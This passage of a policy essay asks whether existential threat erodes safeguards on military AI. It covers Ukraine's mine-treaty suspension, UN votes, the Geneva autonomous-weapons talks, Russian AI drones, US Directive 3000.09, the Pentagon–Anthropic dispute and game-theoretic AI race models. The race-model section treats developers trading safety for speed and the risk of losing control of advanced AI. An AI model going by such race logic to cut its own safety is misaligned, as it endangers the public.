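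Other critics think it matters who or what decides to kill, even if the number of deaths is the same. Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, argued in 2013 that a machine cannot appreciate the value of a life, and that letting it decide who dies offends human dignity. The obvious reply is that an artillery shell cannot appreciate the value of a life either, and a gunner 20 kilometres away never sees the people it kills. Heyns's objection is strongest when no human has thought about the target at all. The commander has at least decided that armoured vehicles on this track are worth attacking, so her decision is closer to the gunner's than to an order to kill everything in sight.

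The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that it is unjust to use a weapon if nobody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths it causes. In his view, a programmer can't foresee every choice the software makes, a commander doesn't control those choices, and punishing a machine is pointless. But the commander does decide the area, the time and the kind of target, and a court could hold her responsible for those decisions if she knew how often the software made mistakes. The court would also need evidence, and there is little of it when a drone sends back no video.

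### Landmines, a safeguard given up openly

An anti-personnel mine also attacks without anyone choosing the victim. In 2005 Ukraine ratified the 1997 Ottawa Convention, which bans such mines "under any circumstances". In June 2025 Zelensky signed a decree to leave the treaty. But under the treaty, a withdrawal by a state at war can't take effect until the war ends. In July, Ukraine instead notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation.

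Ukraine argued that the mine ban had left it at a disadvantage, because Russia never joined the treaty and uses mines on a vast scale. General treaty law allows a state to suspend a treaty after a fundamental change of circumstances that the parties did not foresee. Critics answer that the parties clearly foresaw war, since they banned mines in all circumstances and blocked withdrawal during a conflict. The critics have the better legal argument. Ukraine's military argument is easier to accept, because mines need no crew and Ukraine holds long stretches of front with few soldiers against infantry advancing on foot.

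Ukraine knew how much harm mines do to civilians. In a November 2025 working paper, Ukraine and other states reported 947 incidents in which explosives left by Russia killed or injured 1,345 people (Albania and other states, 2025). Almost 137,000 square kilometres of Ukrainian land and sea needed inspection, though much of that area may turn out to be safe. The states also condemned Russia for using mines indiscriminately. Ukraine could sign the paper without strictly contradicting itself, because a separate protocol on mines still binds both countries. That protocol restricts how armies use mines, for example by requiring them to record minefields, but does not ban anti-personnel mines altogether. Ukraine therefore replaced a ban with limits, which greatly reduces protection for people who will farm the land after the war.

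Allied governments did not agree on a response. The United States, which is not a party to the treaty, had decided in November 2024 to send Ukraine anti-personnel mines, eight months before the suspension. In November 2025, a UN committee voted on a resolution supporting the treaty. Ukraine abstained, according to the UN voting record. So did Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which had all decided to leave the treaty. Only Russia voted against the resolution.

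### Ukraine's votes and statements

Ukraine has not claimed that the threat to its survival exempts its use of AI from the law. In its 2025 submission to the UN, Ukraine based its right to develop military AI on self-defence, but listed the use of AI weapons without regard for humanitarian law among the risks. It also warned of fully autonomous weapons, humans losing control over military decisions, and hackers interfering with a weapon's ability to attack selectively. It noted that no international framework controlled the spread of such weapons.

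Domestic policy has been looser. The digital ministry's white paper aimed not to limit military AI. It also promised to obey international laws, but Bondar told Nover that these "don't exist". She overstated this, because the general duties of international law apply to every weapon. Still, a promise to follow them is easy to make if nobody checks.

Ukraine's UN votes are mixed. The figures below come from Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) and the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

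| General Assembly resolution | For | Against | Abstained | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Neither opposed nor abstained |
| Military AI, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Neither opposed nor abstained |

Ukraine abstained on the autonomous weapons resolution in 2024, but in 2025 it either voted for the resolution or did not vote. The 2025 resolution called for work on a possible instrument "with a view to future negotiations", so Ukraine at least did not abstain on a text that pointed towards new rules. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Romania made the same change, which suggests that it was not peculiar to Ukraine. Mako wrote in Small Wars Journal that Ukraine had supported resolutions emphasising the human role in the use of force. That is too generous as a general description,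 given the 2024 abstention, although Ukraine did co-sponsor an earlier resolution on military AI.

Such votes can also reflect rivalries between states. In 2025 Ukraine voted against a resolution on transparency in outer space that Russia and China had sponsored, though it probably doesn't object to transparency in space. But hostility to Russia can't explain why Ukraine abstained on the 2024 resolution on autonomous weapons, because Austria put that resolution forward and Russia voted against it. Ukraine more plausibly abstained to keep its options open.

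### The Geneva decision of November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. On 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript, an expert group adopted a report on its three years of work, including possible elements of an agreement. The group left open whether the agreement would be binding.

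On 21 November, the parties gave the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the parties would decide its legal status only after the drafting. Seven countries, including Austria and Brazil, had proposed negotiating a binding treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had set 2026 as the deadline for starting such negotiations, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

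Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, traced how the text was weakened overnight. Under the draft at about two in the morning, the experts were still to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, after Russian objections, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was gone. Løvold, whose newsletter belongs to Lex International, a group that campaigns for international law, blames both Russia and the United States, but diplomats quoted in the Guardian said the Americans had been looking for a consensus.

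Russia argued that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons. Most governments replied that the people who wrote it did not have automated targeting in mind. The commander's case partly supports both sides. A lawyer can assess her drone under existing law, but that law sets no specific limit on errors, the size of the search area or how long the drone may hunt. Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the International Committee of the Red Cross, told UNITED24 Media that there was clearly a need for clarity. A new protocol could limit the search area and time. It could also ban autonomous weapons that target people, which Human Rights Watch says many supporters of a treaty want. Such a ban would outlaw Kokhanovskyy's "Terminator mode" but might still permit an attack on an armoured vehicle.

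There is little evidence of Ukraine's own position in Geneva. Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's report, lists Ukraine among the states that said they supported or would accept a new protocol. It also says that Britain, France and Germany resisted being bound by a new law, so the willingness European states expressed may have meant little. Ukraine would gain from a rule that also restrained Russia, but its experience with the mine treaty gives it good reason to be wary of one that Russia could decline to join.

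### Did law or allied opinion hold any safeguard in place?

The argument that threatened states drop their safeguards holds only if nothing else, most obviously law or allied opinion, keeps those safeguards in place strongly enough. In Ukraine, the safeguards with the clearest legal protection did not last longest, as they should have if law were decisive. Ukraine suspended the ban on anti-personnel mines, although the ban was explicit in a treaty with more than 160 parties and a clause against leaving during a war. Yet the government has not publicly given up human confirmation of targets, which no treaty expressly requires. Fear of friendly fire explains that difference better than the law does.

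There is also little sign that allies pressed Ukraine to keep its software under tighter control. The Netherlands' *UNGA 1C80*, a statement to the General Assembly's disarmament committee, accepted the "military necessity" of autonomous capabilities, provided their use was grounded in humanitarian law. Ukraine co-signed a paper with the European Union (2025) that restated the EU's commitment to obey that law in full. Neither commitment required a person to approve each strike.

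Ukraine has also limited one outside check. When it joined the International Criminal Court in January 2025, it invoked a clause that lets new members reject the court's jurisdiction over war crimes by their nationals for seven years. The clause may have little effect, because Ukraine had accepted the court's jurisdiction over the conflict in earlier declarations. But the government probably expected some effect, since it chose to invoke the clause.

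The mine decision fits poorly with the prediction that states keep burdensome rules on paper but stop applying them, because Ukraine could have stayed in the treaty and laid mines quietly. It may have judged that it could not hide large-scale use, and the departure of five nearby countries made an open break less embarrassing. Ukraine's legal obligations meant it had to notify the UN and defend its reasons, but they did not stop it from dropping the safeguard.

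The public record therefore mostly supports the assumption on treaties and allies. It is a poor guide to the law's less visible effects, since votes and decrees don't record a pilot holding fire because of her training, or a commander never asking for a weapon he believes to be illegal.

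## Comparison with Russia and with states whose survival is not at stake

Law and allies did little to hold Ukraine's safeguards in place, but that doesn't prove that fear for the country's survival weakened them. Jamming, cost or ordinary rivalry could have had the same effect. A state drops a safeguard once *w* × *c* exceeds a threshold *h*, where *w* is the weight the state puts on military advantage and *c* is the advantage it gives up by keeping the safeguard. A threat to survival raises *w*, while jamming raises *c*. If *h* is 10 and jamming pushes *c* from 4 to 11, even a state in no danger, with *w* at 1, drops the safeguard. Comparing Ukraine with Russia, which fights under the same jamming, and with the United States, which has rivals but no invader, may help to separate these explanations.

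### What captured Russian drones contain

The V2U is a Russian attack drone that appeared on the Sumy front in north-eastern Ukraine. *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone* (Hubina, 2025) quoted Ukraine's military intelligence as saying that the drone's key feature was the ability to search for and select targets by itself. If so, the V2U is more autonomous than a drone whose pilot picks the target before software takes over.

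The parts of a wrecked V2U alone don't show whether a person or the software chose its last target. The drone carries a Chinese minicomputer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, which could recognise vehicles in video but could also be there for navigation. According to Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone*, it has only one satellite-navigation module, probably because Ukrainian jamming had made satellite signals unreliable, and it presumably also navigates by camera. It also has a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator. Pilots can use that link to fly the drone by hand, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Intelligence Reveals Specifications of Russia's AI-Powered V2U Strike Drone*.

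Ukrainian intelligence has an interest in alarming allies and exposing Russia's suppliers. Outsiders can check a part number more easily than a claim about how software behaves. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) includes the caveat "if these reports are true".

The OECD incident database entry *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) claims that the drone has attacked groups of people, including at markets. This is weak evidence because the summary is AI-generated, the OECD does not endorse it, and it says the drone has no communication channels, even though the drone has a modem. Even a confirmed strike on a market would not show whether the software had mistaken shoppers for soldiers or a person had aimed the drone there.

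Shahed-type drones raise a similar problem. Ukrainian intelligence examined one with the board number MS001 and found the standard model's flight controller and navigation system, plus better video streaming and a new processing unit built around an Nvidia Jetson computer. UNITED24 Media's *Russia Deploys Upgraded Shahed Drones With Nvidia AI and Western Tech* reported that the examiners saw "potential AI capabilities". The standard model flies to coordinates entered before launch. The additions might let software choose a target near the end of the flight, but the streaming video might equally let a distant operator choose it, which would increase human control.

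The evidence for Russian terminal guidance is better. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Military Analyze Russian Drone Equipped with MV Tech* describes how the commander of the Birds of Magyar, a Ukrainian drone unit, analysed a captured Russian FPV drone fitted with this guidance. Ukrainian jamming had brought the drone down in the Kherson region before it could lock on to a target. The Institute for the Study of War found that both armies struggled to put machine learning on drones in 2024 and early 2025 and turned to fibre-optic cables instead.

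Kateryna Stepanenko, who studies Russia at the same institute, told Euromaidan Press that Russian operators still had to determine the target, but that drones were increasingly able to pursue it from there. She said that neither side yet had automatic decision-making. She said this after Ukraine had published its claims about the V2U, so either Russia seldom uses the drone's most autonomous mode or that mode does less than Ukraine says.

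Ukraine and Russia faced the same jamming and adopted the same two remedies at about the same time. Jamming alone can explain this, without fear of national extinction as a cause, provided that Russia's leaders do not have that fear too.

### Does Russia count as a threatened state?

Russian diplomats accept human control in principle. In their working papers for the Geneva talks on autonomous weapons, they have said that people should be able to intervene and switch a weapon off, but that each state should decide what form control takes. Besides direct control by an operator, the forms they accept include limiting the targets, area and duration of an attack beforehand, so a V2U sent to look for vehicles in a marked zone could count as under human control. Russia publishes little about how its forces apply this position.

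Moscow also describes the war as existential. On the day of the invasion, Putin spoke of a threat to Russia's existence. A year later, in February 2023, he told state television that the West wanted to break up the country and that the Russian people might not survive if it succeeded. If he believes this, *w* is high in Moscow too, and Russia can't serve as the unthreatened state in a comparison.

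There are good reasons to doubt that Russia faces a comparable danger. Russia could withdraw its army and still exist, a choice Ukraine does not have. Russia's nuclear weapons also make its conquest very unlikely. After calling up about 300,000 reservists in autumn 2022, the Kremlin relied for years on volunteers attracted by high pay. A government that expected the state to perish would probably have risked the unpopularity of another call-up.

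But the first premise concerns what decision-makers fear, and leaders can fear for themselves. A defeat that left Russia intact might still end Putin's rule. Nobody outside the Kremlin can measure whether that prospect raises *w* as much as a threat to the state does, but if it does, Russia and Ukraine are too similar on this point for the comparison to test the premise.

### Piloted drones over Kherson

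The city of Kherson, on the right bank of the Dnipro, is within reach of Russian drone crews across the river. In May 2025 the UN's Independent International Commission of Inquiry on Ukraine reported that these crews had been systematically attacking civilians in the area since July 2024. They had killed almost 150 people and injured hundreds, hitting ambulances and people who were walking, cycling or driving. The commission interviewed residents and examined hundreds of videos, many of which had appeared on Russian Telegram channels.

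The commission concluded that the attacks amounted to murder as a crime against humanity. In October 2025 it extended the finding to more than 300 kilometres along the river and reported over 200 dead. It added the crime of forcible transfer, because the attacks had driven thousands of people from their homes. Russia denies targeting civilians and did not answer the commission's questions.

The pilots in these attacks watched their victims through cameras as they steered the drones or dropped explosives, so the strikes had a human in the loop. Human authorisation protects cyclists from software that mistakes them for soldiers, but not from pilots who recognise them as civilians and decide to kill them. Protection from such pilots has to come from orders, discipline and the prospect of punishment.

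Software that blocked drone attacks on civilians would not solve the problem either, because commanders who wanted civilians dead would leave it out.

The commission could not finish its inquiries into alleged Ukrainian drone attacks on civilians in occupied territory, partly because it had no access. UN human rights monitors separately counted at least 395 civilians killed and 2,635 injured by short-range drones up to the end of April 2025, with 89 per cent of these casualties in territory that Ukraine controlled. Most of the rest were in Russian-occupied areas, so Ukrainian pilots have evidently hit civilians too, though the figures don't show how many of those strikes were mistakes.

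### What the American directive allows

The United States has had a published policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023), requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It classifies weapons by who selects the target.

Under the American directive, a semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected. A drone with terminal guidance qualifies even if nobody can call it off after lock-on, so the policy resembles the weak version of Ukraine's reported rule. A weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The operator may select a group, such as a particular formation of tanks, but not a type of tank. A drone that attacks the first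 armoured vehicle it finds in a square kilometre would therefore be autonomous. The directive probably does not cover a fibre-optic FPV, because it excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before fielding. The officials must check, among other things, that the weapon can stay within the time and area its commander intended, that testers have tried it under realistic conditions against a resourceful enemy, and that lawyers have reviewed it. If a software change takes the weapon outside what they approved, it needs a new review.

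Some defensive systems are exempt from the senior reviews. To qualify, a system must target equipment rather than people, and an operator must be able to stop it. It must also protect a staffed installation, a crewed vehicle or a deployed uncrewed vehicle against attacks that leave little time to respond or come in overwhelming numbers. An interceptor such as Ukraine's Octopus would probably qualify if it guarded a staffed power station and an operator could call it off. The 2012 directive already had a similar exemption, a decade before Shahed attacks on Ukrainian cities began.

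The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior reviews in cases of "urgent military need". The waiver does not remove the requirement for human judgment or the duty to obey the law of war. The rule thus allows for the pressure described in the first premise, but makes a named official responsible for the decision to waive the reviews.

Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who conducted some of the experiments on automation bias, ran the Pentagon office responsible for the directive's 2023 revision. He told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". Outsiders can't easily judge how strict the reviews are. A spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the Pentagon could not comment on the review of any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

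### American policy in 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Donald Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September). The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), says that earlier administrations slowed the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy" while competitors moved forward with little regard for human oversight. Its stated motive is therefore to stay ahead of rivals. But the order also requires rigorous testing and AI that people can monitor and correct, so it is unclear whether the new directive will be weaker. The Pentagon does not appear to have published it by early December.

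Senator Ruben Gallego feared that the update would be weaker. In a letter a week after the order, he warned of risks to American and allied troops and asked what would reduce those risks if the update shortened testing or limited commanders' ability to exercise judgment (Gallego, 2026). Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argued for tightening the definitions.

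Congress was considering stronger rules at the same time. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill on 10 June that would write the human-judgment requirement and the review process into law. The bill would also require ways to stop a weapon, records of how it selected targets and a database of failures and near misses. Yet the bill also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomous weapons and military AI. The Pentagon's budget request, meanwhile, would have cut the office for operational testing by two-thirds.

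The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that Pentagon AI projects were already failing at times to follow the department's own guidelines closely. Eisner (2026) reported the finding in October in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. The projects surveyed included ones for recognising targets and for seeing through camouflage. Evidently, an army can neglect its written safeguards even when it is not in danger of destruction.

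### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The American AI company Anthropic supplied its model, Claude, to the Pentagon, which began using it in connection with military operations in 2024. Anthropic relaxed its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed that AI contracts permit "any lawful use". He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave him three days to accept. Anthropic refused on 26 February. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) gives the chronology from the appeals court's opinion.

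The government designated Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain, when it could have ended the contract and bought from someone else. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the president and Hegseth also told all federal agencies to stop using the company's products and barred defence contractors from any business with it, even business unrelated to the military.

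There are two lawsuits because Hegseth made two designations under different laws, according to Anthropic's appeal brief (2026). The California court suspended one designation in March. In August the court ruled that it was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. The court called the government's record of its reasons "slim".

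The federal appeals court in Washington took the opposite view of the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law about the security of government purchases. In April the court refused to suspend it while the case went on. Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the court's reluctance to manage how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict". On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one, finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude's presence in its systems was a security risk. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was part of that risk.

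In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposed companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

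The Pentagon has a serious argument. Elected leaders answer for the conduct of a war, and a commander needs to know that a supplier won't restrict a system during the war. An official could accept this and still oppose autonomous weapons. Removing Anthropic's terms would not have authorised such weapons, because Directive 3000.09 still applied.

But the Pentagon can rewrite the directive, because it is a policy and not a statute. A contract that forbids a use would still forbid it after a rewrite, while one that permits "any lawful use" would not prevent a use that the new policy allowed. The dispute was therefore about a real outside check, even if no weapon changed as a result.

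The United States was at war during part of the dispute, but its survival was not at stake. War, rivalry and a government's wish to control its suppliers were enough to produce severe pressure. Ukraine is in far greater danger, yet it isn't known to have punished DevDroid for leaving automatic firing switched off. But DevDroid, unlike the other company, was waiting for better evidence from soldiers and had not written a prohibition into a contract.

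### Countries that left the mine treaty

Withdrawals from the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines, support the first premise better. No country had left before 2025. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December of that year, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. All five border Russia, counting its Kaliningrad region, and all gave the Russian threat as a reason. More than 150 other countries stayed. This evidence is unusually strong because a government has to notify the UN when it leaves the treaty.

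Rivalry and cost do not easily explain why the departures were concentrated among Russia's neighbours. Yet none of the five countries that left was being invaded, so fear of a future war was apparently enough. Norway also borders Russia but said it would stay, which shows that countries with the same enemy can weigh a safeguard differently.

### Comparing the three drone powers

| | Ukraine | Russia | United States |
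|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Officials say a human must confirm targets, but have published no text | Accepts human control, in whatever form each state chooses | "Appropriate levels" of human judgment, with senior reviews, exemptions and a waiver |
| Fielded practice | Terminal guidance and largely automated interceptors; one unconfirmed report of a fully autonomous attack | Terminal guidance; the V2U may select its own targets; pilots have hunted civilians | AI-assisted targeting and supervised defensive systems; little public detail |
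| Threat | An invasion that could end the state | Leaders claim a threat to national existence, which the facts support poorly | Wars and rivals, but no danger to national survival |
| Accountability | State auditors and prosecutors examine purchases; no published legal reviews of AI drones | Almost no public scrutiny; no answers to UN investigators | Courts, Congress and a public auditor; individual weapon reviews stay secret |

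Survival pressure is a poor explanation for Ukraine's use of terminal guidance or supervised interceptors, since the United States permitted both long before Ukraine needed them. It better explains how quickly and widely Ukraine has used them. It is also a plausible reason for Ukraine's lighter testing, although the United States might test a $400 drone lightly too.

Three countries are too few to show why safeguards differ. Ukraine is in greater danger than the United States, but it also faces more jamming, has less money and is short of soldiers, and any of these could explain a difference in safeguards. A better test would include a country that fights under heavy jamming but doesn't fear for its existence, and one that does fear for its existence but still has working radio links. Russia might be the first kind, but only if its leaders don't believe their own claim that the war threatens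 Russia's existence.

The countries also differ greatly in how much they disclose. A public auditor exposed the Pentagon's lapses, while most of what is known about Russian drones comes from wreckage, victims and Ukrainian intelligence. A country that publishes its rules and audits can therefore look more careless than one that hides both. The three countries also influence one another's choices. Russia and Ukraine copy each other's drones, and in its June 2026 order the United States cited competitors' use of autonomous technology as a reason to move faster. If Ukraine's war has helped persuade Washington to loosen its rules, the United States is no longer a clear example of what a country does when its survival is not at stake.

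## Race models of AI development and what the war says about them

Race models use mathematics to describe how countries or companies speed up because their rivals do. In these models, each rival chooses how much safety to give up for a better chance of being first. Nearly all of them concern the race to build advanced AI, which nobody has finished, so there is little to check them against. The drone war offers a partial check, because Russia and Ukraine have been racing to put AI into weapons and outsiders can see some of the results.

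### How much safety a leader can keep

The best-known model is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In it, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a randomly drawn capability, *c*, and picks a safety level, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

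A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity between teams. When *e* is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and when *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability and the leader is ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can let it win. That is worth *s*(1 − *e*) to the follower on average, because the leader's AI works with probability *s*. Or the follower can overtake by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*, which is worth almost *s* − *d*. Overtaking pays if

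*s* − *d* > *s*(1 − *e*), or more simply *s* > *d*/*e*.

The leader wants as much safety as it can have without losing, so it chooses a safety level of *d*/*e* (its lead divided by enmity), or 1 if *d*/*e* is above 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same result. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4, the leader can keep a safety level of 0.5, because the follower's expected payoff is then 0.3 whether it overtakes or not. If enmity rises to 1, the leader can keep a safety level of only 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 per cent.

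The follower never overtakes the leader, but only because the leader gives up safety to stay ahead. A race can therefore be dangerous even if the same team leads throughout.

Enmity has much the same effect here as *w*, the weight a threatened state puts on military advantage. A state whose rival might destroy it has good reason to value the rival's success at zero or below. Armstrong and colleagues leave out enmity above 1, but extending their reasoning shows that it would not lower safety any further with two teams. A follower that takes no precautions still can't make up a lead of *d*, so the leader can always keep a safety level of *d*.

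Their most surprising result is that information can make a race more dangerous. For two teams whose capabilities range from 0 to 1, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| What each team knows | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 50% |
| Only its own capability | 56% | 67% |
| Both capabilities | 42% | 67% |

A team has a reason to take risks if it knows that it is weak or that its rival is close behind. A team that knows nothing about its own or its rivals' capabilities lacks both reasons. Adding teams usually increases the danger too. At an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 50 per cent with two uninformed teams and 80 per cent with five.

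### What safety research changes

In that model, safety only slows a team down. In later models, safety research can make the technology less dangerous over time, but two models from autumn 2026 differ on whether this makes the race less intense.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, modelled three companies, or "labs", that divide their computing power between capability research, safety research and customers. The race starts with AI that automates machine-learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later system less dangerous, so a month of delay has some value.

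Gan measures danger as total hazard, the sum of the monthly risk rates. At full speed it is 1.39, which corresponds to a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that served all three labs' interests, the labs would accept another month of delay if it cut total hazard by 0.0025. A racing lab counts only its own third of the danger it adds, so it needs a cut three times as large, 0.0075. It also fears losing the market to a rival, which adds another 0.075 and brings the total to 0.0825, about 33 times the cut needed under the common rule.

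In Gan's scenario, racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. The common rule would extend this to 69 months and cut the chance to about 6 per cent, but only by nearly halting capability research. These figures aren't forecasts. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 per cent from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and set the strength of competition so that the labs race at the assumed speed. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead, a racing lab demands about seven times as much as the common rule, rather than 33 times.

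If safety research became 25 per cent more productive and the labs kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 63 per cent. But the labs respond to the lower danger by racing faster, so the chance falls only to 66 per cent. In the cases Gan tested with more productive research, the faster race cancelled 26 to 34 per cent of the reduction in risk.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, gave safety research a different role. Two firms choose how fast to develop AI while a safety threshold, which could represent the state of research on controlling AI, rises at a fixed speed. Both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits, but only while at least one firm's capability is above the threshold.

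Suppose that two firms are level, and that both firms' profits would grow by 10 per cent a year if they raced, and by 6 per cent if they kept to the threshold, which moves at 60 per cent of full speed. They would gain from pacing themselves if racing carried a risk of more than 4 per cent a year. If the threshold moved at 80 per cent of full speed, they would gain from pacing at any risk above 2 per cent. Faster safety progress therefore favours pacing, because the firms give up less growth by staying safe.

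Even if all firms would gain from pacing themselves, each might still try to pull ahead. Fudenberg and Koh find that firms race when the hazard is low and can pace themselves when it is high, while either outcome can last at levels in between. If the hazard is low enough, firms race no matter how close safety progress comes to full speed.

The models disagree because in one, safety research makes speed less dangerous, while in the other it raises the speed at which developers can move safely. Which model is closer to reality may depend on whether developers can tell where the threshold is. Neither model allows for the possibility that racing slows safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that it would, by leaving less time to study AI at each level of capability and drawing people and computing power away from safety.

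### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. In a trust dilemma, each side prefers restraint as long as it expects the other to show restraint too. Reliable information about a rival might be enough to end a trust dilemma, but ending a prisoner's dilemma also requires penalties or rewards that make restraint the better choice for each side.

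*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the American research organisation RAND, showed that the same race can be either. In its model, two countries each choose careful or accelerated development of AI that could replace people in most tasks. The first to succeed receives a payoff of *A* and the second receives *B*. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance falls to *x*. Acceleration by either country lowers both countries' payoffs by *c*, the expected harm from a less safe system.

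With *A* at 100, *B* at 20 and *x* at 0.25, one country's expected payoffs are:

| What the countries do | Shared cost of 10 | Shared cost of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 60 | 60 |
| Only this country accelerates | 70 | 50 |
| Both accelerate | 50 | 30 |
| Only the rival accelerates | 30 | 10 |

When the shared harm is 10, a country does better by accelerating whatever its rival does, so this is a prisoner's dilemma. When the harm is 30, a country that trusts its rival to be careful should be careful too. The threshold is (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*), which here is 20. In both cases, a country that expects its rival to accelerate should do the same, because it will suffer the shared harm anyway.

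Katzke and Futerman (2025) argue that a race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is a trust dilemma. They start from two assumptions that people often use to justify racing, that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states put their survival first. If both are true, they say, a race also raises the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the technology, so a state that wants to survive should prefer cooperation. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, likewise found that adding cumulative existential risk to a game-theoretic model of an AI race could make cooperation possible.

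Both arguments work only if leaders believe in the danger. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit chance of losing control if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. In RAND's terms, such officials see a large gap between *A* and *B*, so they again face a prisoner's dilemma even if they estimate the shared cost correctly.

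Sometimes a race poses no dilemma. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which two players who are always safe earn 59 points each. Two who are always unsafe earn 68, but each may lose everything at the end. If the chance of that loss is below about 13 per cent, players do better on average when both are unsafe. The dispute over what to call the race is therefore largely about how big the danger is compared with the prize, and how leaders judge it.

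### Two arguments that use the war

Dasdan makes the most direct use of the drone war. He looks for five conditions that together make a failure to cooperate likely:

- there are several independent actors;
- each must choose between restraint and an action that harms the others;
- the harmful action pays whatever the others do;
- everyone would be better off if all showed restraint;
- restraint is hard to enforce.

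He argues that AI development plausibly meets all five, though he doesn't claim to have proved it.

In his view, each side's drones in the war put pressure on the other, both sides have a strong incentive to match the enemy, and no authority can enforce restraint. He does not claim that both armies would be better off with fewer drones, because a mutual limit might favour one of them. He is right to be cautious, because Ukraine uses drones partly to make up for its shortage of soldiers and shells, so an equal limit could well hurt it more than Russia. In that case Ukraine would prefer the race to mutual restraint, and the war would not be a prisoner's dilemma.

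The two countries also had no agreement to limit drones, so the war can't show whether one would have held. Dasdan describes the war as "an illustration of the pressures involved, not as a confirmation of the framework".

Even as an illustration of race models, the war in Ukraine mixes two kinds of pressure. An army may automate because its enemy is doing so, which is the rivalry that the models describe. But Russian jamming would have pushed Ukraine towards onboard software even if Russia had never put AI on a drone. The models omit this second kind of pressure, since their teams try to develop AI faster than one another but never disable one another's work.

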